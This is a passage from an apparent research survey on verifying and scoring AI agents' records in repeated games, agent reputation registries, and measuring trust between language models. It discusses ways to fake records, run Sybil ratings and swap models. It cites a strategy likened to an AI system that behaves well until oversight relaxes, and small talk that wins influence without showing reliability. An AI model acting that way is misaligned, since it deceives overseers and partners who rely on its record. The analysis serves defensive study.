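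A Merkle tree makes a large set of records more efficient to verify. Software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. If the root of 1,000 records is public, anyone can confirm that a particular record belongs to the set using only ten other hashes. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes such trees for signed logs of agents' actions but does not test the design. Kroehl (2026), in *From Specification to Deployment*, describes MolTrust, a working registry run by his company. It publishes its roots on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

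These methods protect an honest player from a cheating partner, but they don't protect an outsider from two players who conspire. Such players can agree on their moves in private and then exchange valid hashes. They can even invent the whole match afterwards, unless they had to publish the first hashes before the reveals. In a laboratory, one experimenter usually controls both agents and could hold both keys, so signatures would add little. A better check is for someone else to repeat the experiment with the published prompts and code.

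The methods also work best when the moves are purely digital. A signed C or D is the move itself, but a signed delivery note only states that the repair firm delivered the part. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a customer might try to damage a competitor's reputation by falsely reporting a failure. They suggest that both sides put down deposits and that a panel of people or AI agents settle disputes. An outsider would then rely on the panel's judgement as well as the signatures.

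### Missing matches

A record can be genuine in every detail and still mislead if its owner has left out the bad matches. Suppose an agent cooperates at random in 75 per cent of rounds and plays 100 matches of ten rounds each. The chance that it cooperates throughout a given match is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

The agent can therefore expect five or six perfect matches. If its owner publishes only five of them, the record shows 50 cooperations and no defections, and the beta score is 51/52, or 0.98. Checking the hashes and signatures won't reveal the omission, because they are all valid. A Merkle tree won't reveal it either, because it can prove that a record is in the set but not that the set is complete.

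The remedy is to register each match before play. Both agents sign an entry listing their names, the rules and a serial number, and a public log records it. A match without a result then leaves a visible gap. In the example, an outsider would see 95 gaps and could calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. If the agent defected in every missing round, its score would be 51/1,002, or 0.05. If it cooperated in all of them, its score would be above 0.99. This range is so wide that the published matches are of very little use as evidence. If only one match out of 20 were missing, and the agent cooperated in every round of the others, the range would be 0.95 to 0.995.

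A gap in the record does not show who caused it. B might register a match with A and then disconnect to damage A's record. Signed hashes help because they show which player stopped responding and in which round.

Registration also can't reveal matches that nobody registered. An owner could test an agent privately and register only the matches the agent is likely to do well in, or run 20 copies under different names and keep the one with the best results. Customers can limit this by counting only matches that they or an independent organiser arranged.

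An organiser can also make staged matches rarer by choosing partners at random. If one party owns 10 of the 1,000 agents in a pool, each of its agents meets an ally in only about 1 per cent of matches, but the share rises to 90 per cent if the party owns 900. How well random pairing works therefore depends on how many identities one party can create.

### Which agent and model played?

A valid signature shows that someone used A's private key, but not which language model chose the move or whether a model chose it at all. A's owner might switch to a cheaper model, or have a person play the important rounds. In Li's design, an agent's identity can include its model version, but that label is only as reliable as whoever supplies it. Kroehl lists model integrity among the things MolTrust does not cover.

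Secure hardware offers better evidence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a customer require remote attestation before sharing sensitive data. The agent runs in a protected part of a processor, which can supply the customer with proof that the code loaded there is correct and unmodified. For an open model, the proof could cover the model file and so identify the exact version. If the model runs on its provider's servers, proof from the agent owner's processor can cover only the program that sends the requests. The provider would then have to sign each reply and state which version produced it.

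A validator can also rerun the job from the same input, with a hash committing the agent to its original input and output. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum, proposed this in its first draft. Its later text also mentions zkML, which uses cryptographic proofs to show that a particular model produced an output.

Repetition is harder with language models, because the same prompt might produce cooperation on one run and defection on the next even if no one cheated. The validator needs the same settings and random seed, or has to run the prompt many times and check whether the recorded move was plausible. A long series of unlikely moves would suggest that a different model had played, though a single one would prove little.

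### From records to reputation

Tomašev and colleagues describe three models of reputation, which differ in the evidence they collect:

| Model | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ledger | The outcome of every completed task, including failures, deadlines and resources used | An agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks |
| Web of trust | Signed credentials from other agents for particular skills | The other agents may be allies |
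| Behavioural metrics | How clearly an agent explains its work and how well it follows safety rules | The explanation may not match what produced the action |

Reputation is an agent's public history, whereas trust depends on the customer and the task. A customer might consider an agent's reputation good enough for a 20-dollar part but not for a boiler.

Another proposal is for customers to issue a signed credential after accepting a piece of work. These credentials record only successes, so an agent that completed 50 jobs and failed another 50 would have as many as one that completed 50 and never failed. To tell the two apart, a prospective customer would need the failures recorded in the ledger or a list of all the jobs each agent had accepted.

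MolTrust combines signed interaction records with endorsements from other agents. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and has the following form:

score = 0.6 × direct endorsements + 0.3 × indirect endorsements + 0.1 × variety + interaction bonus − penalties

A direct endorsement counts for more if the endorser has a high score, and its weight halves every 90 days. Indirect endorsements reflect the reputation of the endorsers' own endorsers. Variety measures how many fields of business the endorsements come from. The interaction bonus comes from the signed records and is at most 10 points.

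Publishing the formula lets anyone with the underlying data recalculate the score, but recalculating it can't confirm that the data is truthful. Signed interactions, the best-verified part of MolTrust's evidence, contribute at most a tenth of the full score. Most of the rest comes from endorsements, which are opinions. A few founding agents also have minimum scores of 60 to 85, regardless of penalties.

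A party that owns two agents can fabricate a signed interaction between them, because it holds both of the keys that the record needs. Kroehl's argument that the two-key requirement makes a cooperating partner necessary is wrong in this case. MolTrust has a second defence for such cases, which penalises agents whose sets of endorsers are too similar. It divides the number of endorsers that two agents share by the number that endorse at least one of them, and applies a penalty if the result is above 0.8. Two agents with the same four endorsers have a ratio of 1, so each loses 40 points. If two agents have nine endorsers each and share eight of them, their ratio is 8/10, which isn't above the threshold, so the penalty doesn't apply.

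There is little evidence on how well MolTrust works. In April 2026, after two months of operation, it had 54 agents and 57 endorsements. An ordinary agent needs three different endorsers before it gets a score, so 57 endorsements could have given scores to at most 19 ordinary agents. Kroehl reports that nobody had attacked the registry or simulated an attack on it, that he had not compared other weights or thresholds, and that no outside firm had audited its security.

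### What happened in a large open registry

The ERC-8004 standard describes separate registries for agents' identities, ratings and independent validation, and its ratings registry accepts ratings from almost anyone. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all identity and rating events on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working validation registry on any of them.

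| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
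| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a rating from a flagged reviewer | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs while posing as many independent participants. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the ratings. Without the flagged ratings, most rated agents on that chain and on Base have no score. For agents that kept some ratings, the flagged ratings had typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

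Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, directly or through other accounts. This is good evidence of a connection but doesn't prove common ownership, because one account, such as a currency exchange's, might fund many unrelated people. A careful attacker could also avoid the flag by funding each account separately, so the true shares could be lower or higher. Members of the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which supports the suspicion of common ownership.

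A lack of evidence for an interaction also does not quite prove that none took place, since a reviewer may have used an agent without attaching a receipt. On Base, however, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly use. Some of the others may have paid in another way or from another account, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Manipulation was extremely cheap. A rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains, and on every chain the median agent needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90. The registry also allows ratings far outside the usual range of 0 to 100. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *t*, an attacker needs a single rating of

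(n + 1)t − nm

If an agent has ten ratings that average 90, a single new rating of −350 would lower its average to 50 (11 × 50 − 10 × 90 = −350). The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

The standard's designers expected users to select reviewers they trust, and warned that an average of all the ratings is open to Sybil attacks. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the services meant to assess the reviewers did not yet exist. Even honest ratings are hard to combine. Some reviewers used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, and the field that holds these scores can also hold an agent's revenue in dollars.

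Some of these problems came from changes to the design. In the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could leave feedback. This would have kept out strangers but might have let an agent choose who reviewed it. In the live version, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it, and an owner can get round that ban by opening a new account. According to HODLFM, a cryptocurrency news site, the developers replaced a fixed score with open-ended values before the launch, to allow for negative numbers and revenue figures. The open-ended values made the extreme ratings possible.

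### Proposed repairs and later drafts

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes, which they have not built or tested. Each has a weakness:

| Repair | Weakness |
|---|---|
| One standard test that separates working agents from reserved names | A Sybil agent can offer a working service too |
| A fixed unit and range for each kind of rating | Reviewers can still lie within the range |
| A median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence | It fails if most of the ratings are false |
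| Proof of a payment or task with each rating, or at least a mark on ratings without one | Allies can pay each other and send the money back |
| A deposit, or more weight for reviewers who have paid more | Honest customers with little money lose influence |
| Treating accounts with a common source of funds as one reviewer | Attackers can use separate sources, and unrelated people can share one |

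No single repair is enough. The median, for example, withstands false ratings as long as they are fewer than half, but flagged reviewers wrote more than 90 per cent of the ratings on two of the three chains. The registry would first have to remove or group those reviewers. Proof of payment would then make new false ratings somewhat more expensive, especially if the registry took a fee that allies couldn't return to each other.

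Developers have proposed financial penalties as well. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, one of them promotes AgentBond, a product that has an agent put down a deposit before it accepts a job. If the agent fails, the client receives the deposit. Its makers say that nobody can fake the resulting score because it uses only financial transactions. But two allies could stage a record with real transactions by completing paid jobs for each other and never disputing them.

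The later drafts mostly do not address the rating problem. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), covers ERC-8294, which its sponsors submitted in June 2026. It would let a customer require validation from several validators and specify how many independent operators they must come from. That could make it harder for one dishonest validator to approve bad work, provided someone checks that the operators are independent. ERC-8294 does not change the existing registry contract. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that two more drafts followed in October, covering group decisions and links to agents' skills, tasks and identities.

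Registrations have kept growing. A live counter by ASPERN, a commercial tracker, has shown 941,317 registrations, 22 per cent of which had a readable description.

### Abandoning a bad name

An agent with a bad reputation can register again under a new name. Once the repair firm's sales agent has kept the boiler money, its price-weighted score is no better than a newcomer's, so it loses nothing by taking a new name, and the new name hides the theft. In general, if new names are free, no agent has to keep a score lower than a newcomer's.

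*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models players who meet at random and can change their names. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have established themselves. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. Letting people change their names freely therefore leads to some mistreatment of honest newcomers.

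The usual payoffs show roughly how this works. Suppose established players cooperate with each other for 3 points a round, and a newcomer must cooperate for one round while its partner defects, which earns it 0. An established player who defects and changes its name gets 5 points now and 0 in the next round. Staying honest would earn it 3 points in each. With a continuation probability of δ, honesty is at least as good when

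3 + 3δ ≥ 5

or δ ≥ 2/3. This assumes that newcomers are rare. At δ = 0.9, an honest newcomer loses 3 of the 30 points it could otherwise expect. If players can choose to defect in a round with five times the normal stakes, one round of dues no longer deters them. It takes five rounds, and the honest newcomer loses about 12 of its 30 points.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. Friedman and Resnick discuss an entry fee, which lets others trust newcomers at once but shuts out anyone who expects to earn less than the fee. They also discuss free names that nobody can replace. These stop an agent from starting over after a theft, but an honest agent could also be stuck with the consequences of an early mistake.

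MolTrust attaches violations to an agent's owner, so a new agent with the same owner inherits them. The owner can escape them by registering under a new identity, unless the registry has checked who the owner is. An ordinary agent also scores zero until it has endorsements from at least three fields of business. This hinders someone who creates many fake agents, but it would also give the repair firm's agent a score of zero if it had delivered thousands of parts and done nothing else.

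Tomašev and colleagues suggest the milder approach of limiting agents with little reputation to small transactions and supervising them more closely. If the limit were 20 dollars, a thief could steal at most 20 dollars under each new name. This is enough to discourage theft if a new name costs more than that or if the thief needs a long time to get a first customer under it.

Agents in ERC-8004 are transferable tokens, so someone could also buy one with an excellent record and then cheat its customers. The blockchain lists every transfer, and a careful scorer would start a new record after each one. But an honest firm that moved its agent to a new account would then lose the agent's history.

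### What an agent played and why

Suppose B claims that its defection in round 3 was a software fault. The signed record proves only that B played D. If the hash in step 2 had also covered the model's raw reply, an outsider could read that reply and check whether the software had misread a choice to cooperate. This is a good reason to commit to the reply as well as the move.

A signed explanation is weaker evidence. The signature can show that B's explanation existed before A revealed its move, but not that the explanation is accurate.

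Li's design mostly avoids the question of motive. Each agent publishes a hash of its policy before it acts, and its logs record what it then does. If B had committed to Tit-for-Tat, its unprovoked defection in round 3 would be a clear breach, whatever the reason. But even if B had kept to the policy for all 20 rounds, an outsider wouldn't know whether it cared about its partner or only about its score.

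An investigator who has the exact model version and the full prompts can also rerun round 3 with one detail changed. If B usually defects when the prompt describes A as forgiving and cooperates when the prompt describes A as likely to retaliate, B's original defection probably depended on the risk of retaliation.

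## Does cooperation show that an agent trusts its partner?

Suppose an outsider has confirmed that A cooperated in 15 of its 20 rounds with B. A may have cooperated because it trusted B, but it could also have done so to earn more points, to avoid retaliation, out of a habit from its training or because a prompt told it to cooperate. This is why Perret and colleagues object to treating cooperation as trust.

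Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2005), in *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, argue that trust and cooperation are impossible to tell apart in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player can show distrust only by defecting, and cannot show trust while doing so. They report that Pruitt and Kimmel reviewed more than 1,000 studies in 1977 and concluded that people fail to cooperate mainly because they lack trust, not because they are greedy. But when a player defects out of fear, its partner may mistake the fear for greed and retaliate.

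Moves alone therefore can't confirm or refute a claim like the one in the first version of Anwar and Georgalos's study, that people cooperate with GPT-5.2 without trusting it the way they trust one another.

### When cooperation is evidence of trust

An agent that cooperates may hope to gain from it, but it is still relying on its partner, because it risks getting 0 points. Similarly, we say that someone who lends money at interest trusts the borrower, even though the lender hopes to profit.

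The strength of this reply depends on the game. In the earlier calculation for Grim Trigger and constant defection, a selfish player had to be at least 50 per cent sure that its partner was cooperative before cooperating at a continuation probability of 0.6, but only 6 per cent sure at 0.9. Cooperation in the first round is therefore fairly good evidence of trust in the shorter game but very weak evidence in the longer one.

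The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that also cares about its partner's points. By cooperating, the agent loses 2 points and its partner gains 3 if the partner cooperates, while the agent loses 1 and its partner gains 4 if the partner defects. An agent that values its partner's points at two thirds or more of its own will cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. A language model trained to be helpful might well have such preferences.

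Trust can even make an agent cooperate less. The DeepSeek model described earlier began to defect because it inferred that its opponent always cooperated.

An experimenter can test the different explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain or fear of retaliation | Tell the agent that its partner can't see its moves | It falls |
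| Habit | Use a partner that always defects | It hardly changes |
| Instruction | Remove the instruction | It falls |
| Trust | Change only the partner's past record | It rises with a better record |

Expected gain and fear share a row because they are hard to separate. An agent that hopes for future cooperation would also lose it if its partner retaliated. The last test isn't conclusive either, since an agent that follows Tit-for-Tat by rote will also cooperate more with a partner that has just cooperated. A clearer test would give the agent some way to show trust other than cooperating.

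### Separating reliance from cooperation

Yamagishi and colleagues designed a game for this purpose. In one version, both players receive 10 coins in each round and decide how many to entrust to their partner. Each then decides whether to return the partner's coins, which doubles them, or keep them. If a player entrusts n coins and its partner entrusts m, the player ends the round with

| | Partner returns the coins | Partner keeps the coins |
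|---|---|---|
| **Player returns the coins** | 10 + n | 10 − n |
| **Player keeps the coins** | 10 + n + m | 10 − n + m |

The partner's decision changes the player's earnings by 2n coins in either row, so n measures how much the player relies on its partner. Returning the partner's coins is the cooperative choice because it costs the player m coins and gives the partner 2m. The record now has separate numbers for trust and cooperation.

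In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player can protect itself from a partner it distrusts only by defecting, which also hurts the partner. In a game where players choose how many coins to entrust, it can entrust fewer and still return everything it receives. Yamagishi and colleagues report that people who did this earned more than people who used strategies such as Tit-for-Tat.

Being able to choose how much to risk also seems to raise cooperation. Japanese players with a fixed partner returned the coins 76 per cent of the time when they chose how many to risk and 66 per cent when a computer chose, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Americans, the figures were 90 and 58 per cent, from only 60 people.

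How much people trusted their partners did not always match how often those partners cooperated. When Americans met a new partner in every round, they entrusted an average of 6.8 of their 10 coins, although partners returned them only 53 per cent of the time. They therefore got back about 1.06 coins on average for each coin they entrusted, hardly enough to justify the risk. Japanese players got back only 0.94, so they lost money by trusting, yet they still entrusted about half of their coins.

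Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that cooperation leads to trust, not the other way round. One of their experiments partly supports the reverse. They grouped people by how much they said they trusted others in general. When people could choose how much to depend on their partner, the trusting group cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds and the less trusting group in 49 per cent. Without this choice, the figures were 45 and 53 per cent.

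### Trust as less checking

Another way to separate trust from cooperation is to see how often an agent checks on its partner. Suppose the household's shopping agent can pay 1 dollar to test a part from the repair firm, and loses 20 dollars if it accepts a faulty part untested. If it only wants to keep its expected costs down, it will test when it thinks the chance of a fault is above 1 in 20. If it stops testing, that shows it thinks the risk is lower.

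Perret and colleagues first posted a formal model of this idea in September 2025. Two players play a repeated game, and a player must pay a monitoring cost ε to find out whether its partner cooperated. Tit-for-Tat pays it every round because it copies its partner's last move. Always Cooperate and Always Defect never pay it.

The model adds a strategy called Trust-based Cooperation. It starts by playing Tit-for-Tat and checks its partner's move every round. Once it has observed the partner cooperate θ more times than defect, it cooperates without checking every move, and instead checks each round with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the match.

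In the main examples, a match lasts 50 rounds on average, θ is 3, p is 0.25 and ε is 0.25. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round before the cost of checking. Against a partner that always cooperates, three strategies make identical moves but check very different numbers of rounds:

| Strategy | Moves | Average number of checks | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | All C | 0 | 1 |
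| Tit-for-Tat | All C | 50 | 0.75 |
| Trust-based Cooperation | All C | 3 + 0.25 × 47 ≈ 15 | 0.93 |

An ordinary record of moves doesn't show whether a player cooperates because it trusts its partner or for some other reason. Counting how often the player checks its partner's moves can help distinguish these cases, but a low count isn't enough to establish trust. Always Cooperate never checks because nothing it might find would change its next move. The sign of trust is that a player checks less often after its partner has built up a good record.

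Less checking also helps exploiters. The model includes one that cooperates until it reaches its partner's trust threshold and then always defects. It defects about 4 times before a check catches it when p is 0.25, and about 21 times when p is 0.04. Perret and colleagues compare this strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

To find out when trust raises cooperation, researchers simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful strategies. They compared populations with and without the trusting strategy and the strategy that exploits it. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding these two strategies increased cooperation at every monitoring cost tested, because Tit-for-Tat became too costly as monitoring costs rose. At high costs, though, Always Defect was still the most common strategy.

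Adding them made little difference in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. There, Tit-for-Tat helps cooperation get started, and then Always Cooperate, which loses no payoff to checks, takes over.

The results change if players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Two Tit-for-Tat players fall into a cycle of retaliation after a single error, whereas a trusting player misses any error in a round it doesn't check. At error rates of up to 10 per cent, trust raised cooperation in all the games studied, including the Stag Hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helped most at error rates of 2 to 3 per cent.

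The model makes important simplifications, since players can't regain lost trust and θ and p are fixed instead of adapting to the risk of exploitation. The model shows that a trusting strategy can succeed, but not that language models use one. Perret and colleagues suggest measuring trust in experiments by how often someone pays to check. They cite a trust-game experiment in which people checked less often when checking cost more and in later rounds. An experimenter should therefore keep the price constant, because a drop in checking caused by a higher price will look like a rise in trust.

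### Six models in an escape room

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) applied this measure to language models. Each team had three copies of one model and a scripted teammate. Every agent knew the answer to its own arithmetic puzzle, and the team needed all four answers to form a password. For the other puzzles, an agent could see who had endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent could pass, pay one coin to see and solve someone else's puzzle, or submit a password. The right password let every survivor escape, and a wrong one killed the agent that submitted it. If nobody submitted a password, one agent died at random. Each agent started with 4 coins and kept what was left if it escaped, so it could lose out by trusting carelessly or by checking endlessly.

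Some models tend to check more than others, regardless of how their teammates have behaved. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which could reason within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. On this measure, a model trusts its teammates if remembering their good record makes it check less.

The scripted teammate either answered correctly throughout or failed in chosen games of an 11-game series. Each model played five series with a reliable teammate, ten with each pattern of failures, and at least 50 separate games without memory. The table gives the number of checks per game, and its last two columns give the share aimed at the scripted teammate. Newer models have since replaced all six.

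| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, reliable teammate | Checks, one failure in game 1 | Share, no memory | Share, one failure in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
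| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable teammate, the four larger models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than their versions without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about as much with memory as without. GPT-5.4 mini checked about 40 per cent less with memory, but Chen contradicts herself on whether this difference is statistically significant.

It is less clear which agents the models had learned to trust. Claude Opus 4.6 cut its checks on the scripted teammate from about 1.2 to 0.2 a game (the number of checks multiplied by the share aimed at that teammate). Its checks on the other agents fell from about 3.7 to 1.2, or about 70 per cent of the total fall. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks on the other agents made up about 95 per cent of the fall. These other agents were copies of the same model, and they may have earned trust by solving their puzzles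 correctly. The teams may also have learned a routine that ended games quickly and left little time for checks.

Chen argues that learning the game can't be the whole explanation, because checking depended on the scripted teammate's record. The argument is convincing for three of the four larger models, which checked more after an early failure than with a reliable teammate. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one early failure made no difference to the number of checks (2.19 against 2.20).

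GPT-5.1 provides the best evidence that a model can distrust one particular partner. After the scripted teammate failed once early on, GPT-5.1 checked it about 0.6 times a game with memory, compared with 0.2 without, while its checks on the others fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro also shifted its checks toward the teammate that had failed. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, much as they did without memory.

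This difference between the models may not be a lasting trait, because the Claude models did single out the teammate after it failed twice at the start:

| Games in which the teammate failed | Opus 4.6, checks per game | Opus 4.6, share aimed at teammate | Sonnet 4.6, checks per game | Sonnet 4.6, share aimed at teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
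| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

Chen concludes that clustered failures cause much longer suspicion than the same number of failures spread apart. The comparison between failures in games 1 and 2 and failures in games 1 and 5 supports this only for where the models aimed their checks, because the number of checks was almost the same. And Opus aimed fewer of its checks at the teammate after clustered failures in games 4 and 5 than after spread failures.

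These averages also cover different parts of the series, because they leave out the games in which the teammate failed. The average for failures in games 4 and 5 includes three games played before any failure, while the one for failures in games 1 and 5 includes three games played after only one failure. A fairer comparison would use only the games after the last failure.

In Chen's figures for games 9 to 11, Opus was more suspicious after clustered failures at the start (55 per cent) than in the middle (39 per cent). GPT-5.1 was more suspicious after failures in the middle (92 per cent, against 82 per cent after failures at the start), and so was Gemini 3.1 Pro (43 against 21 per cent). The damage from breaking a record of reliability therefore seems to depend on the model.

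The two early patterns would produce almost the same trust score. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the beta formula gives a teammate 0.80 at the end of the series if it failed in games 1 and 2, and 0.79 if it failed in games 1 and 5. Someone who used the formula to predict whom Sonnet would check could therefore be badly wrong.

### Reliability, honesty and the cost of suspicion

The models that checked less often scored higher, but not always because they had learned to trust. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every pattern of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. Among Flash agents, 99 per cent of deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. GPT-5.4 mini showed only weak signs of trust, but it checked little from the start and scored 3.44 coins with a reliable teammate, more than either Claude model. The game also rewards low checking directly, since agents keep the coins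 they don't spend on it.

Trust did not keep every model's score up when conditions worsened. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins with a reliable teammate but only 1.86 after failures in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored less with a reliable teammate (3.08), but its score fell only to 2.70 after the same failures.

The study is limited as a measure of trust between agents mainly because its scripted teammate makes mistakes but never betrays anyone, and gains nothing from a wrong answer. The experiment therefore measures trust in a teammate's reliability, not trust that a partner with something to gain will refrain from exploiting the agent. A model might check a dishonest partner very differently from a careless one, since a dishonest partner can choose to cheat when it isn't being checked.

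The samples are also small. Five series per model give only a rough idea of how much the results vary, and Chen presents the differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and the scripted teammate always held the fourth one. Models usually checked the first two puzzles first, so they had less chance to check that teammate in a short game. Giving the teammate a different puzzle in each series would remove this problem.

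### What models say about trust

Asking an agent whether it trusts its partner would take much less work than inferring trust from records of play. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested whether models' answers match their behavior. In July 2025, they paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each with a copy of itself. Newer models have since replaced all three.

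They tried to build trust in 24 ways. Eight used small talk in different styles, such as humour or compliments, and six used a prewritten friendly conversation. Five used a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), most of which described a trusting relationship, and another five combined these prompts with small talk. Then they measured trust in three ways:

- **Questionnaire.** The model answered 18 questions about its partner's dependability and predictability and about its faith in the partner.
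- **Investment.** The model decided how much money to give or invest in 12 situations, with budgets of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 dollars.
- **Persuasion.** The partner argued against the model's answers to 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of political figures. The researchers counted how often the model changed its answer.

Small talk affected the three measures very differently. It raised the score for faith by about 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on its style. It also made models about 15 to 18 points more likely to change their answers to the contested questions, even though the partner's arguments were the same with and without it. But the share of the $100,000 budget that models invested changed by anywhere from −10 to +6 points.

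Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 methods by how much they raised each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are exactly reversed:

| Questionnaire | Investment, $10 | Investment, $1,000 | Investment, $100,000 | Persuasion, contested questions | Persuasion, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
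| Dependability | −0.05 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Faith | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Predictability | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

If all these measures captured the same kind of trust, the correlations should be clearly positive, but only one is above zero. Measures of the same type agreed much better. For example, the correlation between the two persuasion tests was 0.88.

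Buyl and colleagues describe the relationship between stated trust and the other measures as ranging from weak to strongly negative, but there is little evidence that it is negative. With 24 methods, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Only two of the 15 correlations are, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 comparisons. It is safer to conclude that methods that make models express more trust don't reliably make them act on it.

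The correlations also combine the three models, so they don't show whether a model that claims to trust its partner invests less than one that doesn't. Each measure also has weaknesses. The questionnaire asks whether the partner has kept its promises, even though it may not have made any in the conversation. The investment prompts include a simple request for a gift, which measures generosity, and a one-round prisoner's dilemma, which again confuses trust with cooperation. One system prompt tells the model that it is "open to persuasion", so the model may be persuaded more often just because it is following instructions.

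Small talk contained no such instruction, but it still made models easier to persuade. A partner could use small talk to gain influence without showing that it was reliable. An analyst who relied on the questionnaire could miss this danger, because the methods that raised persuasion most did not consistently raise stated trust.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on which agent one wants to assess. A household choosing between sellers needs to know whether a seller will exploit it, not whether the seller trusts its customers, so it should look at the seller's moves. The seller's motive matters less as long as its incentives stay the same, since a seller that delivers parts only because it fears a bad rating still delivers them.

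A household that wants to assess its own shopping agent should look at what the agent checks. Suppose two agents buy the same parts from the same firm, but one tests every part and the other tests none. Their purchases would look identical, but the agent that tests none would be much easier to cheat.

An experimenter could measure both in one match by hiding each player's moves and charging a small fee to see them. Moves would show how an agent treats its partner, and payments would show how closely it watches. To get a trust score, the experimenter could compare the agent's checks on a partner with a good record (c) with the checks that a memoryless version makes (c₀):

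trust = 1 − c/c₀

By this formula, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.73 in the escape room with a reliable teammate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.08. The score is undefined for an agent whose memoryless version never checks, and negative for an agent whose experience has made it more suspicious. An experiment can measure trust in a partner's honesty only if the partner can also gain by defecting.

A higher trust score isn't always better. If one in ten parts from the repair firm is faulty, an agent that skips the 1-dollar test loses an average of 2 dollars per part. The household would want its agent to keep testing, even though this lowers its score.

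## Do the measurements hold when the wording, the stakes or the game changes?

A trust score is useful only if the agent behaves similarly outside the experiment. Some of the results so far suggest that it may not. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents went from almost constant cooperation to mostly defecting when a description changed from prose to bullet points, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and most of them in another. But a new game or description can give an agent a good reason to act differently, so these results don't show how much of the variation is a fault in the measurement. A stricter test changes something that gives the agent no good reason to act differently.

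### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, the game stays the same. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting still earns more in a single round, and cooperation under Grim Trigger still requires the same continuation probability, because the multiplier λ cancels out:

(λT − λR)/(λT − λP) = (T − R)/(T − P)

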